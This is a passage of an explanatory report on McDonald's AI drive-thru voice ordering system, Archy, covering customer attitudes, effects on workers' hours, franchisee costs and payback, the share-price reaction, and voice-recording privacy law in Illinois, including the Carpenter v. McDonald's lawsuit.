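
People who have used the technology are somewhat more positive. In YouGov's survey, 14% of those who had ordered from a drive-thru chatbot preferred it, compared with 2% of those who had not. A large majority of users still preferred something else. These percentages imply that only about one in six respondents, or roughly 200 people, had used one.

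Toast's figure for experienced users is much higher. Of the 38% who knew they had dealt with a restaurant's AI, 81% rated the experience positively and only 5% negatively. But the AI in question included chatbots and recommendations, which people often choose to use, so those who already liked AI were probably more likely to have tried it. Drivers usually don't find out about a voice assistant until they reach the speaker. Intouch's mystery shoppers, who had to order at real drive-thrus in 2026, were less enthusiastic, and 22% called the interaction difficult.

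### Do the objections hold up?

Lost jobs are the most common objection. Among YouGov's respondents who would not choose a chatbot, 51% said one reason was that it replaces workers. Job losses were also the biggest worry in Toast's survey, named by 33%. More accurate software won't win these customers over, because it can replace workers more completely. McDonald's says it does not intend to reduce staffing, but Restaurant Business warned that replacing order-takers with a robot could damage the company's reputation even if cutting jobs isn't the goal. Customers who hear software at the speaker can't tell whether the worker it replaced now has another job in the kitchen.

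The loss of human contact came close behind in YouGov's survey, at 47%. The share was 27% among people who had used a drive-thru chatbot, so many customers may miss the worker less than they expect to. In Toast's survey, 60% said greeting and welcoming guests must stay human, while 28% said so about taking payment. Opinions about automating drive-thru orders may be divided because ordering involves both a greeting and a transaction.

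Jerry Jacobs, a sociologist at the Wharton School, warned against comparing AI with an ideal worker. He told Hong that employees also get tired and make mistakes, and that corporate scripts often limit what they can do for customers. A worker who has to recite a greeting and offer every customer the same dessert doesn't provide much human contact either, but can at least depart from the script when a customer is upset or confused.

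In YouGov's survey, 33% of the people who would not choose a chatbot worried about wrong orders, as did 39% of those who had used one, for whom it was the most common concern. The fear that AI makes more mistakes than people is probably out of date, at least at the chains where mystery shoppers tested voice ordering in 2026.

Customers may be less patient with AI than with workers, even when both are equally accurate. Layne Haaksma, the Metrigy analyst who discussed the data with Hong, said that AI's mistakes "really stick with consumers". Customers may forgive a worker for a missing sauce at lunchtime because they know the worker is busy, but they have less reason to excuse a machine that the company installed to improve the service. Nearly 30% of the mystery shoppers at AI drive-thrus also had to repeat themselves, which is annoying even if the order ends up right.

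The clearest example of a customer getting stuck comes from Alex Susskind, the Cornell researcher who studies restaurant operations. He phoned a local pizzeria and ordered one large pizza, half pepperoni and half plain cheese. The AI assistant kept treating this as an order for two pizzas, even after he corrected it several times. He had no easy way to reach a person, so he drove to the restaurant. Employees told him there was a bug, which the restaurant later fixed, Sataua reported.

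The software seems to have made a familiar error, treating "half pepperoni" and "half plain" as separate items, much as a drive-thru system might turn "one without mayo" into an extra sandwich. A person could have sorted it out in seconds. The bigger failure was that the software didn't hand the call to a person after repeated corrections. Most customers would presumably have hung up and called another pizzeria, so the owner might never have learned about the bug. A company that counts only completed orders and handovers can miss people who give up.

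Drive-thru workers can easily take over an order because they are only a few meters away and already have headsets. But a driver with a curb on one side and a car behind can't easily leave if no one does. The franchisee says Archy hands some orders to workers, but McDonald's has not said whether asking for a person is enough to get one, or how long it takes. Half of Toast's respondents said the lack of a human option would be a reason not to eat at a restaurant, which makes it a more serious problem than an odd voice or an unwanted offer of fries.

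Some people distrust or dislike AI regardless of how it handles their order. In YouGov's survey, 38% of those who would not choose a chatbot said that dealing with one was annoying. The share was 45% among older people and 26% among those under 35. Intouch found that 54% of people aged 45 and over disliked the idea of AI order-taking, compared with 33% of younger adults.

Restaurant Business wrote that young Americans in particular are increasingly skeptical of AI. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the surveys, because someone can worry about what AI will do to their career and still not mind it taking a burger order. But young people's skepticism means McDonald's can't assume the objection will disappear as younger customers replace older ones.

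Distrust can also come from not knowing what the software is designed to do. Michael Schiferl, a public relations consultant, told The Food Institute about his first AI order, at a Wendy's in suburban Chicago. The voice asked whether he wanted medium or large fries, although his combo came with a small. He couldn't tell whether this was a standard question or "a sneaky way to up the order". A worker might ask the same thing, but customers have some reason to suspect that the software is steering every order toward a bigger bill, since chains hope it will increase what people spend, among other benefits.

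Attitudes may be softening. The share of consumers who prefer AI agents rose by more than four percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to Metrigy. One quarter's increase is too little to support Hong's conclusion that consumers will eventually prefer AI, particularly when a single bad experience can put people off.

### Did customers at the test restaurants like Archy?

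McDonald's CEO Chris Kempczinski told investors in September that customers had responded positively because Archy helped make their orders more accurate. "It's not AI is bad or AI is good," he said, according to Durbin, and added that the company tried to be thoughtful about how it used the technology. McDonald's does not seem to have published the satisfaction scores, the questions it asked, or the number of customers who answered.

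His claim could be true even if most Americans dislike the idea of AI ordering. Customers at the test restaurants were rating an order they had just placed, while most people in the surveys were rating something they had never tried. A customer who expected mistakes and got the right order might give a high score.

But a company doesn't usually pick its test restaurants at random. It has good reason to choose well-run ones with cooperative owners and reliable equipment, which might have had happier customers than most before Archy arrived.

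A comparison with the national average would prove little. Suppose 75% of McDonald's customers nationwide are satisfied, and the five test restaurants scored 80% before the test. If the Archy software lowered that score to 77%, McDonald's could still truthfully say that satisfaction there was above the national average. A useful comparison would follow the same restaurants before and after the change, alongside similar restaurants that kept human order-takers.

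Satisfaction surveys can also miss the unhappiest customers. Restaurants often invite people to respond through a receipt or an app after a purchase, which leaves out drivers who give up at the speaker. Such a survey would have missed the two women whose failed orders became famous during the IBM trial, because both drove away without buying anything.

### Would unhappy customers go elsewhere?

In Toast's survey, 40% said they would be less inclined to visit a restaurant that used AI extensively, 19% said they would be more inclined, and 41% said it would make no difference. If close to 40% of customers actually stayed away, voice ordering would badly hurt sales, and Taco Bell would probably not have put it in nearly 900 restaurants.

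People often predict their own behavior badly, partly because they give up nothing by objecting in a survey. At dinnertime, the same person may care more about the price, the distance and their hungry children. Someone who learns at the speaker that AI is taking the order has already driven there and waited in line, so many will complain and order anyway. Bojangles still takes more than a million AI orders a week, although Michael Krimmer, who runs its menu development, told The Food Institute that not every customer had accepted it.

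Customers can also tell a survey that they are comfortable with AI, then choose another restaurant after one irritating order. Patrick Gibbs, the founder of an AI automation agency, told The Food Institute that people who ask for a human still give AI better ratings "when it works". He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and "when it works" excludes the failed orders, which are the most likely to drive people away.

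Sales data would be better evidence than opinions, but McDonald's does not seem to have published any for the five restaurants. Its company-wide results are no substitute. McDonald's (2026) reported that global comparable sales, which exclude the effect of new openings, rose 1.3% in the second quarter, but that quarter ended on 30 June, only a few weeks after Archy became public. The test restaurants are about 0.04% of the chain's US locations, so even if they had lost a tenth of their sales, the national total would have fallen by less than 0.004%.

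McDonald's attracted fewer customers than it expected that quarter. According to QSRweb, it attributed about two-thirds of the shortfall to how it carried out its value offers, and most of the rest to its FIFA campaign in June. The backlash could still have had a small effect, though there is no sign of one.

The closest thing to evidence about customers' behavior comes from Taco Bell, where the supplier says sales at restaurants with voice ordering are on par or better. That makes a large loss of customers unlikely, but there could still be a modest one, because the software always suggests extra items, which could raise spending per order. If 2% of customers stopped coming and the rest spent 2% more, sales would hardly change. At a McDonald's with 1,100 drive-thru orders a day, a 2% loss would mean 22 fewer orders a day.

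McDonald's could look for this effect directly by checking whether loyalty program members who had ordered from Archy came back as often as similar members at other restaurants. The program has nearly 220 million active members worldwide, and some of them identify themselves when they order at the drive-thru. If the comparison ran for several months, it would be better evidence about customers' objections than either the replies on X or a satisfaction score.

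### Does automation leave more time for hospitality?

McDonald's responds to the complaint about human contact by saying that Archy will give workers more time for customers. Borden said employees could use the time it saves for hospitality, or for tasks such as breading chicken by hand. The company is also introducing training that encourages friendlier conversations. Jacobs similarly told Hong that AI could take the repetitive orders while employees greeted customers, answered questions and dealt with problems the software couldn't solve.

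Kempczinski conceded the critics' main point in his June message, writing that automation leaves "fewer opportunities for guests to connect with crew". Restaurant Business similarly wrote that a bot removes one opportunity for hospitality, even if only a warm greeting.

In a Salon commentary, *The AI drive-thru wars aren't really about your order*, Stevens (2026) contrasted McDonald's automation with Chick-fil-A's decision to keep people taking orders. Stevens argued that with the two chains moving in different directions, "hospitality is up for grabs". That seems right as a description of the competition, because if voice ordering becomes equally accurate everywhere, a chain can no longer stand out by having it, but might stand out by having a person at the speaker.

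The company's argument is strongest for customers inside the restaurant, where a worker who no longer takes drive-thru orders can help people at the counter or bring food to tables. Drive-thru customers lose the conversation at the speaker and keep only a short one at the window, so the customers who benefit may not be the ones who lose out.

The time freed by automated ordering would be enough to improve the stop at the window if McDonald's used it there. Borden's estimate of 50 hours a week comes to about seven hours a day, or 23 seconds for each of 1,100 drive-thru orders. A worker could use those seconds to check the bag with the customer, which might make up for an automated greeting. If the worker breads chicken instead, the food may improve, but the customer gets no extra contact.

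Early evidence from other chains does not support the company's argument. Fox News' *Taco Bell tops new drive-thru speed rankings* reports that AI sped up service but lowered friendliness scores in Intouch's 2025 mystery-shopping study. If workers had used the time AI freed up to be more welcoming at the window, those scores should have held steady or risen. Part of the difference may come from Chick-fil-A, which is known for its service and was only in the main study. The restaurants may also have used the time for other work.

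Susskind judges any new restaurant technology by whether it makes the customer's experience "better or more meaningful". Archy could meet that standard by getting orders right and calling a worker quickly when it can't. It could also meet it through friendlier service, but that depends mostly on franchisees, who employ the staff at most McDonald's restaurants and decide how to use the hours the software saves.

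## What would it change for workers and franchise owners?

Archy would probably change what McDonald's workers do before it changes how many there are. The company estimates that Archy could save a typical restaurant at least 50 hours of labor a week, worth about $39,000 a year in wages. McDonald's says it doesn't intend to cut staff, but franchisees employ most of the workers and will decide what to do with the saved hours. Franchisees also face a bill of about $800,000 per US restaurant for the wider upgrade, and many want better evidence that it will pay off.

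### How much labor is 50 hours a week?

Borden's estimate comes to 2,600 hours a year, or about seven a day. The median wage for US fast-food and counter workers was a little under $15 an hour in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At $15, wages for those hours total $39,000 a year, or about $42,000 with the employer's payroll taxes. In California, where large fast-food chains have had to pay at least $20 an hour since April 2024, the wages total $52,000 at that minimum, before payroll taxes.

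The hours saved are a small part of a restaurant's labor. McDonald's equates $100,000 with 2.5% of a US restaurant's sales, which implies average sales of about $4 million. If a restaurant spends a quarter of that on hourly staff at $15 an hour, it uses about 1,280 hours of labor a week, and Archy would save 4% of them. Across all 14,000 US restaurants, that would be about 36 million hours a year, equivalent to 17,500 full-time jobs.

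A drive-thru that is open 18 hours a day needs someone to answer the speaker for 126 hours a week, so the estimated 50 hours saved is only about 40% of that position. The estimate is plausible because the person with the headset usually does something else too, such as taking payments or pouring drinks, and Archy would free only the time they spend talking.

That makes it hard to turn the saved hours into lower labor costs. The savings come a few seconds at a time throughout the day, but a manager can only take a person off the schedule for hours at a stretch. A restaurant with three people on a quiet evening may still need all three. One with 15 people at lunch might manage with 14, but Taco Bell found that a person may do better than the software at lunch and dinner.

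The 50-hour figure is a forecast, and McDonald's does not seem to have published how it calculated it or whether it subtracted the time workers spend on escalations. At the 110 escalations a day estimated earlier, with one minute for each, workers would spend about 13 hours a week handling them. If the forecast doesn't already account for that time, the saving would be closer to 37 hours.

### Will there be fewer jobs?

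Borden says the company doesn't intend to reduce staffing. Jonathan Maze, the editor of Restaurant Business, sees Archy as automating a person's task and can imagine restaurants having no human order-takers in five to ten years. Both could be right, because a restaurant could have nobody taking orders and still employ as many people as before if they all had other work.

There is plenty of other work for staff, particularly if McDonald's goes ahead with hand-breaded chicken. MarketWatch's *McDonald's new bet on chicken hits a snag* (2026) reports that franchisees told Peter Saleh, the BTIG analyst who followed the IBM trial, that breading chicken by hand would require extra kitchen labor. If it took seven hours a day, it would use up all the hours Archy saved. Staffing would stay the same, as Borden said, but the restaurant would save nothing on wages and would depend on the chicken to increase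 sales.

But the company can't carry out Borden's intention alone, because franchisees set their own staffing. Suppose an owner keeps all 2,600 hours, at a cost of $39,000. If food and packaging take 30% of each extra dollar of sales, and rent and fees take another 22%, the owner keeps 48 cents. Sales would have to rise by about $81,000 a year, or 2%, to cover the wages. An owner who doubts that friendlier service will raise sales that much has a good reason to cut the hours instead.

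A cut in hours might not involve any layoffs. Fast-food restaurants commonly replace most of their staff within a year, so an owner can hire fewer people or offer shorter shifts. Cutting fifty hours a week could mean two fewer part-time workers, or ten workers who each lose five hours. At $15 an hour, each of those ten would earn $3,900 less a year, even though McDonald's could truthfully report that nobody had lost a job to Archy.

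Sataua reports that Keith Spencer, a career expert who focuses on how AI affects workers, thinks automated ordering could remove some repetitive duties, but that fewer tasks don't necessarily mean less work. Staff may have to fix mistakes made by technology that was supposed to make their jobs easier.

The time workers spend fixing mistakes depends on Archy's accuracy. On the favorable reading of the company's 90% figure, Archy prevents about 44 mistakes a day at each restaurant. If each takes two minutes to fix, that saves about ten hours a week, nearly enough to offset the time spent on escalations.

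The order-taking left to workers could also be less pleasant, even if there is less of it. With Archy, a worker who used to take easy and difficult orders alike hears mainly from customers the software has failed, some already annoyed, and has to drop another task to answer them. An hour of these conversations is probably more tiring than an hour of ordinary ones.

### What happened after self-order kiosks?

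The self-order kiosk is the closest precedent, because it automated the same task inside the restaurant. McDonald's spread kiosks across the US in the second half of the 2010s. CNN reported in September 2024 that kiosks had created extra work in the kitchen and led customers to order more food, rather than replacing cashiers as many people had expected. Chains moved cashiers to other tasks, such as bringing food to tables and packing online orders.

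This supports Borden's account, but conditions have changed since kiosks spread. Delivery and mobile ordering were growing quickly then, so restaurants had new work for their former cashiers. Estrada reported that Kempczinski now expects customer traffic across the industry to stay flat in the company's wholly owned markets while inflation remains high. A restaurant that serves the same number of customers with less labor per order has less reason to keep all its workers, unless the new chicken and drinks create work as delivery did.

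Kiosks also gave customers time to browse, which is partly why their orders grew. Drivers have less time when a car is waiting behind them. Archy may raise the average bill by suggesting extra items, but one more portion of fries adds little kitchen work.

A higher minimum wage makes labor-saving machines a better investment. In *People Versus Machines* (2018), Grace Lordan and David Neumark studied US data from 1980 to 2015. After minimum-wage increases, low-skilled workers held a smaller share of the jobs that machines could do, and those who had been in such jobs were more likely to be out of work. The study covers the whole economy, and the effects varied by industry.

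Orley Ashenfelter and Štěpán Jurajda collected crew wages and Big Mac prices from almost all US McDonald's restaurants between 2016 and 2020 for *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (2022). They found that restaurants where the minimum wage rose did not adopt touch-screen ordering any faster. Those restaurants passed nearly all of the extra cost on to customers through higher prices.

The likely reason is that McDonald's was installing kiosks through a national program, so local wages had little influence on the timing. The same may be true of ArchIQ. At California's $20 minimum wage, each hour of work Archy does is worth a third more than it would be at $15, but an owner there can't buy Archy until McDonald's offers it.

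Economists disagree about how the $20 wage affected jobs. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2024 that fast-food employment had held steady. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer estimated in 2025 that it had fallen by 2.7% compared with the rest of the country, or about 18,000 jobs. Neither study isolates the effect of automation, so the second doesn't show that automation caused the loss.

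There is little direct evidence of how voice ordering affects staffing. Taco Bell has reported that workers stay longer at restaurants with the system, which would fit with the job being less stressful. But no chain seems to have published how many staff hours its restaurants schedule before and after installing it. Comparing staff hours per 1,000 orders at restaurants with and without the software would be much better evidence than what executives say they intend.

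### What workers and unions can do about it

Coverage of Archy has quoted executives, analysts, academics and one anonymous owner, but hardly any of the people who work alongside it. Crew members at the five unnamed restaurants would know how often they have to step in and whether their hours have changed, but they are hard to find.

Most McDonald's workers in the US don't belong to a union, so no collective agreement limits how an owner can use Archy. The Service Employees International Union has campaigned for higher fast-food pay for more than a decade and supports the California Fast Food Workers Union, which launched in 2024. Neither seems to have published a position on Archy.

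Hospitality workers with a strong union have won protection against automation. In 2023 the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas negotiated contracts that require large casino companies to give advance notice of new technology and to pay workers who lose their jobs to it $2,000 for each year of service. A similar agreement at McDonald's would be difficult to reach because thousands of separate owners employ the workers.

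### Who decides, and who pays?

McDonald's sets the standards that its restaurants must meet, and franchisees pay to meet them. Sherwood News puts a franchisee's initial investment at $1.5 million to $2.8 million, followed by royalties and marketing fees of at least 8% of sales and rent of 6% to 23% of sales. For a restaurant with $4 million in annual sales, rent alone could range from $240,000 to $920,000 a year, so an upgrade that is easy for one owner to afford may be very hard for another.

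Owners have some say in McDonald's rules. The National Franchisee Leadership Alliance, an elected body, has had considerable input into requirements on matters such as remodels, according to Restaurant Business. Brad Bogan, who oversees strategic franchising at McDonald's USA, describes "constant collaboration" with franchisees in Entrepreneur's *McDonald’s Sales Jump 2.4% After They Revived This Old School Strategy*.

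McDonald's and its franchise owners have different financial reasons to want Archy. McDonald's collects a percentage of sales, so it earns more when customers spend more. It gains nothing directly when an owner spends less on wages, because the owner keeps the whole saving. Borden's remark about the savings, "We'd love to see it going into hospitality", makes sense for McDonald's because the company would receive part of any increase in sales from better service, while the owner would pay for the staff hours.

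US franchisees already spend up to $450,000 a decade on required remodels, Durbin reported. The new plan adds $800,000 over time, which covers ArchIQ as well as delivery lockers, more visible coffee counters, bigger play areas and new kitchen layouts. McDonald's does not seem to have published a separate price for Archy, so outsiders can't calculate whether it pays for itself. If an owner cut the full 50 hours, Archy would save money as long as it cost less than about $3,250 a month, or ten cents per drive-thru order.

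McDonald's has promised franchisees worldwide about $8.5 billion in support through 2036, including roughly $5 billion by 2030. Most of that $5 billion will come as lower rent and contributions to building costs.

### How long until owners get their money back?

McDonald's expects the investments to bring the average US restaurant roughly $100,000 a year in extra cash flow. PYMNTS notes that this figure combines savings from ArchIQ, the supply chain and marketing, so not all of it can be credited to AI. At that rate, an owner would need eight years to recover $800,000 without help from the company. McDonald's estimates that it would take about four years with its support, which implies that the company would cover half the cost.

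The calculation also depends on what happens to the 50 hours. McDonald's hasn't said whether the $100,000 includes Archy's wage savings. If it does, and the owner keeps the workers as Borden suggests, the benefit falls by $39,000 to $61,000:

| Share paid by McDonald's | Cost to the owner | Years to recover it at $100,000 a year | Years at $61,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800,000 | 8 | 13.1 |
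| 40% | $480,000 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| 50% | $400,000 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 55% | $360,000 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The company's promises on jobs and payback may therefore conflict. An owner who keeps every worker could wait more than six years for a return, unless better service or hand-breaded chicken brings in enough extra profit to shorten the wait.

McDonald's could plausibly pay half the cost. That would come to $5.6 billion for 14,000 US restaurants, leaving $2.9 billion for the roughly 32,000 restaurants in other countries. This is only about $90,000 each, so the plan works if upgrades abroad are cheaper or receive less support.

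The timing of the support also matters. A rent cut of one percentage point would save a restaurant with $4 million in sales $40,000 a year. Over ten years, that would also cover half the cost, but the owner would have to borrow the full $800,000 at the start. At 8%, the first year's interest would be $64,000, most of the expected benefit. If half the cost were covered upfront, the interest would be $32,000.

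QSR Web describes the efficiency gains as "gross" and says most of them should end up as restaurant profit. Owners can therefore expect to keep less than $100,000, which is another reason the payback table is probably a little optimistic.

### How franchisees responded

Two weeks after the investor day, Littman (2026) wrote in *McDonald’s navigates pushback over Next initiatives* that the cost of the remodels had reportedly surprised franchisees. A few days later, IBTimes UK's *McDonald's Franchisees May Push To Cut $800,000 NEXT Upgrade Costs by 20-40%* (2026) reported an analyst's prediction that owners would negotiate. A 20–40% cut would lower the bill to between $480,000 and $640,000, and the payback period without company support to between 4.8 and 6.4 years. Owners also worried about debt and about delays to tours of the prototype restaurant.

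Franchisees made similar complaints to Saleh in October. They told him that the full cost of a remodel, which he put at more than $1 million, was high, and that McDonald's had not given enough detail about its own contribution. They also said the program lacked "enough test cases to inspire confidence". That criticism applies especially to Archy, which has been tested in five restaurants.

Franchisees are probably less angry than their conversations with analysts suggest. MarketWatch says that owners who answer such surveys "tend to be an irritable bunch", and they have an obvious interest in sounding reluctant while the company is still deciding how much to contribute. The same owners praised the new drinks. None of their published complaints singles out Archy, and the owner behind @McFranchisee was enthusiastic about it. Franchisees object mainly to the price of the whole package and the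 lack of proof that it works.

The dispute had not ended by late November. Owners still wanted to know more about the returns before committing, according to QSR Web's *McDonald’s franchisees push back against $800K restaurant upgrades* (2026). The article put the total cost, including regular remodels, at up to $1.2 million per restaurant.

This could end like the previous remodeling program, which brought in the kiosks. Some of those remodels cost as much as $750,000, and owners had similar doubts about the returns. McDonald's moved the deadline from 2020 to 2022, The Spoon reported, but paid 55% of the cost for restaurants that finished by 2020 and 40% for those that took longer. About 400 franchisees also met in October 2018 and later formed an independent owners' association. McDonald's got its kiosks, but later than planned and after paying much of the cost. A similar compromise now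 seems more likely than an outright refusal by owners, and it could delay Archy even if the software is ready.

### Why did the shares fall?

McDonald's shares fell nearly 5% on 23 September, their largest one-day percentage drop since April 2025. Durbin attributed the fall to the program's price, while Estrada attributed it to doubts about when the benefits would arrive and whether the company could carry out the plan. Kempczinski blamed some of the caution on persistent inflation.

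The structure of the support helps explain the reaction. Rent from franchisees is one of McDonald's main sources of income, so rent relief directly reduces its revenue. Spread evenly, $8.5 billion over ten years is $850 million a year, or about 7% of the company's 2024 operating income of $11.7 billion. More than half of the support is due early, by 2030, while the gains depend on thousands of owners agreeing to build.

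Investors and franchisees were therefore both worried about how much McDonald's would contribute. A larger contribution would let owners recover their investment sooner but cost shareholders more. The fall is weak evidence of what investors think of AI ordering, because Archy was a small part of a day that also covered menus, building work and profit targets.

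## What happens to recordings of customers' voices?

McDonald's tells customers that it may use drive-thru audio to take orders and improve its technology. It gives no fixed date for deleting the recordings and hasn't explained how Archy would recognize a returning customer. These gaps matter most in Illinois, where the test probably is, because state law requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint. A customer sued McDonald's under that law over its earlier drive-thru system, but the case ended in 2023 before the court decided whether the system collected voiceprints.

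### Recordings, transcripts and voiceprints

A recording captures sound, including the driver's voice and anything a passenger says, while a transcript keeps only the words. Nobody can tell from "one McChicken, no mayo" who ordered it, unless the company stores the text with a name, loyalty number or payment card.

A voiceprint is a set of measurements that can identify a speaker. Software typically measures many short slices of speech and condenses the measurements into a list of numbers. When someone speaks again, the software makes a second list and checks how closely the two match. A recording is not a voiceprint, but a company that keeps the recording can make a voiceprint from it years later.

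Illinois lawmakers explained in the law itself that they made the rules stricter because a person can get a new Social Security number after a leak, but not a new voice or fingerprint. A voiceprint could also, in principle, identify the same person elsewhere, such as on a call to a bank.

### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers voiceprints, fingerprints, and scans of the eye, hand, or face. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also get a written release, which can be an electronic signature.

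The company must publish a schedule for destroying the data. It has to delete a voiceprint once it has served its original purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It can't sell the voiceprint, and it generally needs consent to share it.

Texas and Washington also regulate voiceprints, but they leave enforcement to the state attorney general. In Illinois, customers can sue. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher, plus legal fees.

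These amounts used to multiply quickly. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against White Castle, holding that every scan of an employee's fingerprints counted as a separate violation. The legislature overturned that decision in August 2024, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains. A person can now recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier in the same way. On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the limit also applies to cases already pending when the law changed, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

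The change would matter a lot at a drive-thru, where many customers come back every week. Suppose 100,000 people placed a million orders in Illinois, and the restaurant negligently took a voiceprint each time. The damages would be $1 billion at $1,000 per order, but $100 million at $1,000 per person, which is still a strong reason to avoid voiceprints.

### Carpenter v. McDonald's

Shannon Carpenter sued McDonald's in April 2021 over an order at a restaurant in Lombard, a Chicago suburb. His complaint, attached to McDonald's *Notice of Removal* (2021), alleged that the voice assistant extracted his voiceprint and worked out details such as his age, gender, accent and nationality. It also alleged that McDonald's combined voiceprints with license plate scans to recognize customers at any of its restaurants and suggest food based on past visits. Carpenter said McDonald's had not told customers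 about this or asked for their consent. He wanted to represent thousands of other Illinois customers.

The complaint offered little evidence for these claims. It cited a patent from Apprente, the start-up that built the system, for the voice analysis and a technology website for the license plates. McDonald's replied that the patent described software for understanding speech, not for identifying people.

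McDonald's had the case moved to federal court. In November 2021, Judge Charles Norgle sent several claims back to state court because Carpenter had not shown a concrete injury from those alleged violations, according to Bloomberg Tax's *McDonald's Biometric Information Privacy Act Claims Remanded* (2021). Those claims concerned the missing deletion policy and the ban on profiting from biometric data.

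Norgle ruled on the motion to dismiss on 13 January 2022, in an opinion that FindLaw publishes as *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation*. At that stage a judge must assume the customer's factual claims are true. Norgle allowed the main claim, that McDonald's had collected voiceprints without consent, to proceed. He dismissed the claim that McDonald's had shared the data, because Carpenter offered no facts to support it.

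Judge Norgle agreed with McDonald's that pitch, accent or age alone is not a voiceprint, since none of them can identify one person. But software that recognizes spoken orders analyzes speech in a way that "a mere recording device does not", and Carpenter had alleged that McDonald's used it to identify returning customers. Norgle called it a reasonable inference, "though far from proven", that McDonald's had collected voiceprints.

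In a footnote, he said that collecting a voiceprint that could identify someone is enough to break the law, and he rejected the argument that McDonald's had to have identified Carpenter.

### How the case ended

In April 2023, McDonald's asked the court to decide the case without a trial. According to its brief (McDonald's, 2023), the earlier system turned speech into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and matched the sequence directly to menu items. McDonald's said the system did not try to work out anyone's age, gender or identity.

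The hardest question was about the measurements the software made while recognizing speech. Speech recognition often starts by converting sound into numbers that describe its frequencies, and software for identifying speakers can start from the same numbers. McDonald's argued that its system didn't keep these numbers, and that identifying someone would require a program built for that purpose, a model of that person's voice and a long enough sample of speech. Experts for both sides agreed that the system did not have all three.

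Carpenter's own expert concluded that the system "did not perform speaker recognition". This is strong evidence for McDonald's, although it comes from the company's brief, which naturally quotes the most helpful testimony.

McDonald's argument that Carpenter had consented was weaker. The company pointed to a sign at the drive-thru warning of audio and video recording, and to its app's privacy statement. Carpenter had also testified that he could tell the voice was automated but stayed because he wanted the food, and he returned after suing. None of this is a written release for a voiceprint, so the sign probably wouldn't have protected McDonald's if the system had collected voiceprints.

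The court never ruled on these arguments. On 12 July 2023 the two sides jointly asked the court to dismiss the case, with each paying its own costs, Bradley-Smith and Edwards (2023) reported. The two sides did not disclose whether they had reached a deal. Jones Day, the law firm that defended McDonald's, stresses in *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023) that the agreement came shortly after the company's motion for summary judgment. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Carpenter's lawyers thought they would lose. The dismissal was with prejudice, according to Mealey's *Customer, McDonald's*, so Carpenter can't bring the same claim again.

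According to Sataua, a lawsuit filed in 2026 alleges that a separate system, which recommends menu prices, helped coordinate price increases. McDonald's denies the claims.

### How would Archy know a customer's "usual"?

The franchisee's claim that Archy can respond to "Can I get my usual?" has revived the question of whether McDonald's identifies people at the speaker. ABC News repeated the claim without explaining how the feature works, and McDonald's does not seem to have explained it either. Archy may not recognize customers on its own, since it could respond by asking for their loyalty code.

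A loyalty code is the most likely way to identify customers. Customers who use the app can already give a code when they order at the drive-thru, and the code is linked to their past purchases. It works even in a noisy lane, and it identifies only people who choose to use it. The app could also detect when a customer's phone arrives, if the customer allows it to use their location.

A payment card is less useful for recognizing drivers as they order, because they normally pay afterward, but it can still help build their purchase history. McDonald's (2026) states in its privacy notice that it may link a customer's profile to restaurant purchases made with a card they have added to the app. Someone who pays with that card at the window might therefore add to the record of their "usual" without opening the app.

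A camera could read the license plate before the driver speaks, but a plate identifies only the car, and family members who share it may have different usual orders. Carpenter alleged that the earlier system scanned plates, which McDonald's disputed. There is no public evidence that Archy scans plates.

Voice is the least likely way for McDonald's to identify customers, because a loyalty code does it at much less cost and legal risk. To recognize a voice, the software would need an earlier sample from each customer and would have to match it over engine noise, possibly with several people talking. In Illinois, McDonald's would also need a written release from everyone whose voiceprint it took. It could get signatures through the app, but not easily from a passenger who adds to the order.

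Linking orders to accounts could weaken a defense McDonald's used in court in 2023, when it said its voice system's logs contained no customer identities and were separate from its app and payment records. If Archy can retrieve a customer's usual order, the conversation and the purchase history must connect somewhere. McDonald's could still keep the audio separate, for example by sending Archy only a list of past items.

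A case against Meta shows why that separation matters. A Facebook user in Illinois claimed that Meta had taken her voiceprint, and a federal judge in California refused to decide the case in Meta's favor without a trial. The judge said that whether the Illinois law (BIPA) covers voice data depends on whether the data could identify someone. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* quotes the judge: "BIPA applies if it could." The user had evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts. The judge did not find that Meta had broken the law, and declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. Illinois courts don't have to follow the decision, but a company that stores drive-thru recordings next to loyalty accounts would have reason to worry about it.

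### What the privacy notice covers

McDonald's updated its privacy notice on 1 July 2026, a month after the Archy test became public. The clearest passage about the drive-thru, in the section for California residents, allows McDonald's to use drive-thru audio and video to "receive and process orders" and to improve its technology and operations. McDonald's (2025) used the same wording a year earlier, so the company did not add it in response to the publicity about Archy.

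The general part of the notice also lets McDonald's use customers' information to train AI models that help provide its products and services. That information could include drive-thru recordings, which would help teach a system to handle accents and engine noise. But McDonald's does not say whether it trains Archy on the recordings, or whether Google may use them for its own models. McDonald's may share nearly every category of personal information with its suppliers.

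McDonald's USA doesn't include voiceprints or any other biometric category in its list of data collected from Californians. California law requires large companies to list the categories they collect, so this is some evidence that the company doesn't collect biometric data there. It is weaker evidence about the drive-thru test, which is probably in Illinois.

The notice also doesn't cover franchisees, who run most of the restaurants, and refers customers to the franchisees' own privacy practices. Customers can't tell from it who holds a recording made at a franchised restaurant. McDonald's says only that it keeps personal information as long as necessary for the purposes stated in the notice, and some of these, such as improving technology, have no obvious end.

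Customers may have trouble getting a recording deleted. Californians made 1,855 deletion requests to McDonald's in 2025 for all kinds of data, and the company granted 712. One reason it gives for refusing requests is that it can't verify who made them. Someone who ordered without the app and paid in cash would find it hard to prove which recording was theirs. McDonald's would also struggle to connect that recording to a name, which protects the customer's privacy.

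### Does McDonald's have to tell customers that Archy is a machine?

At least two states, Utah and Maine, have general disclosure laws in force that could apply to a drive-thru:

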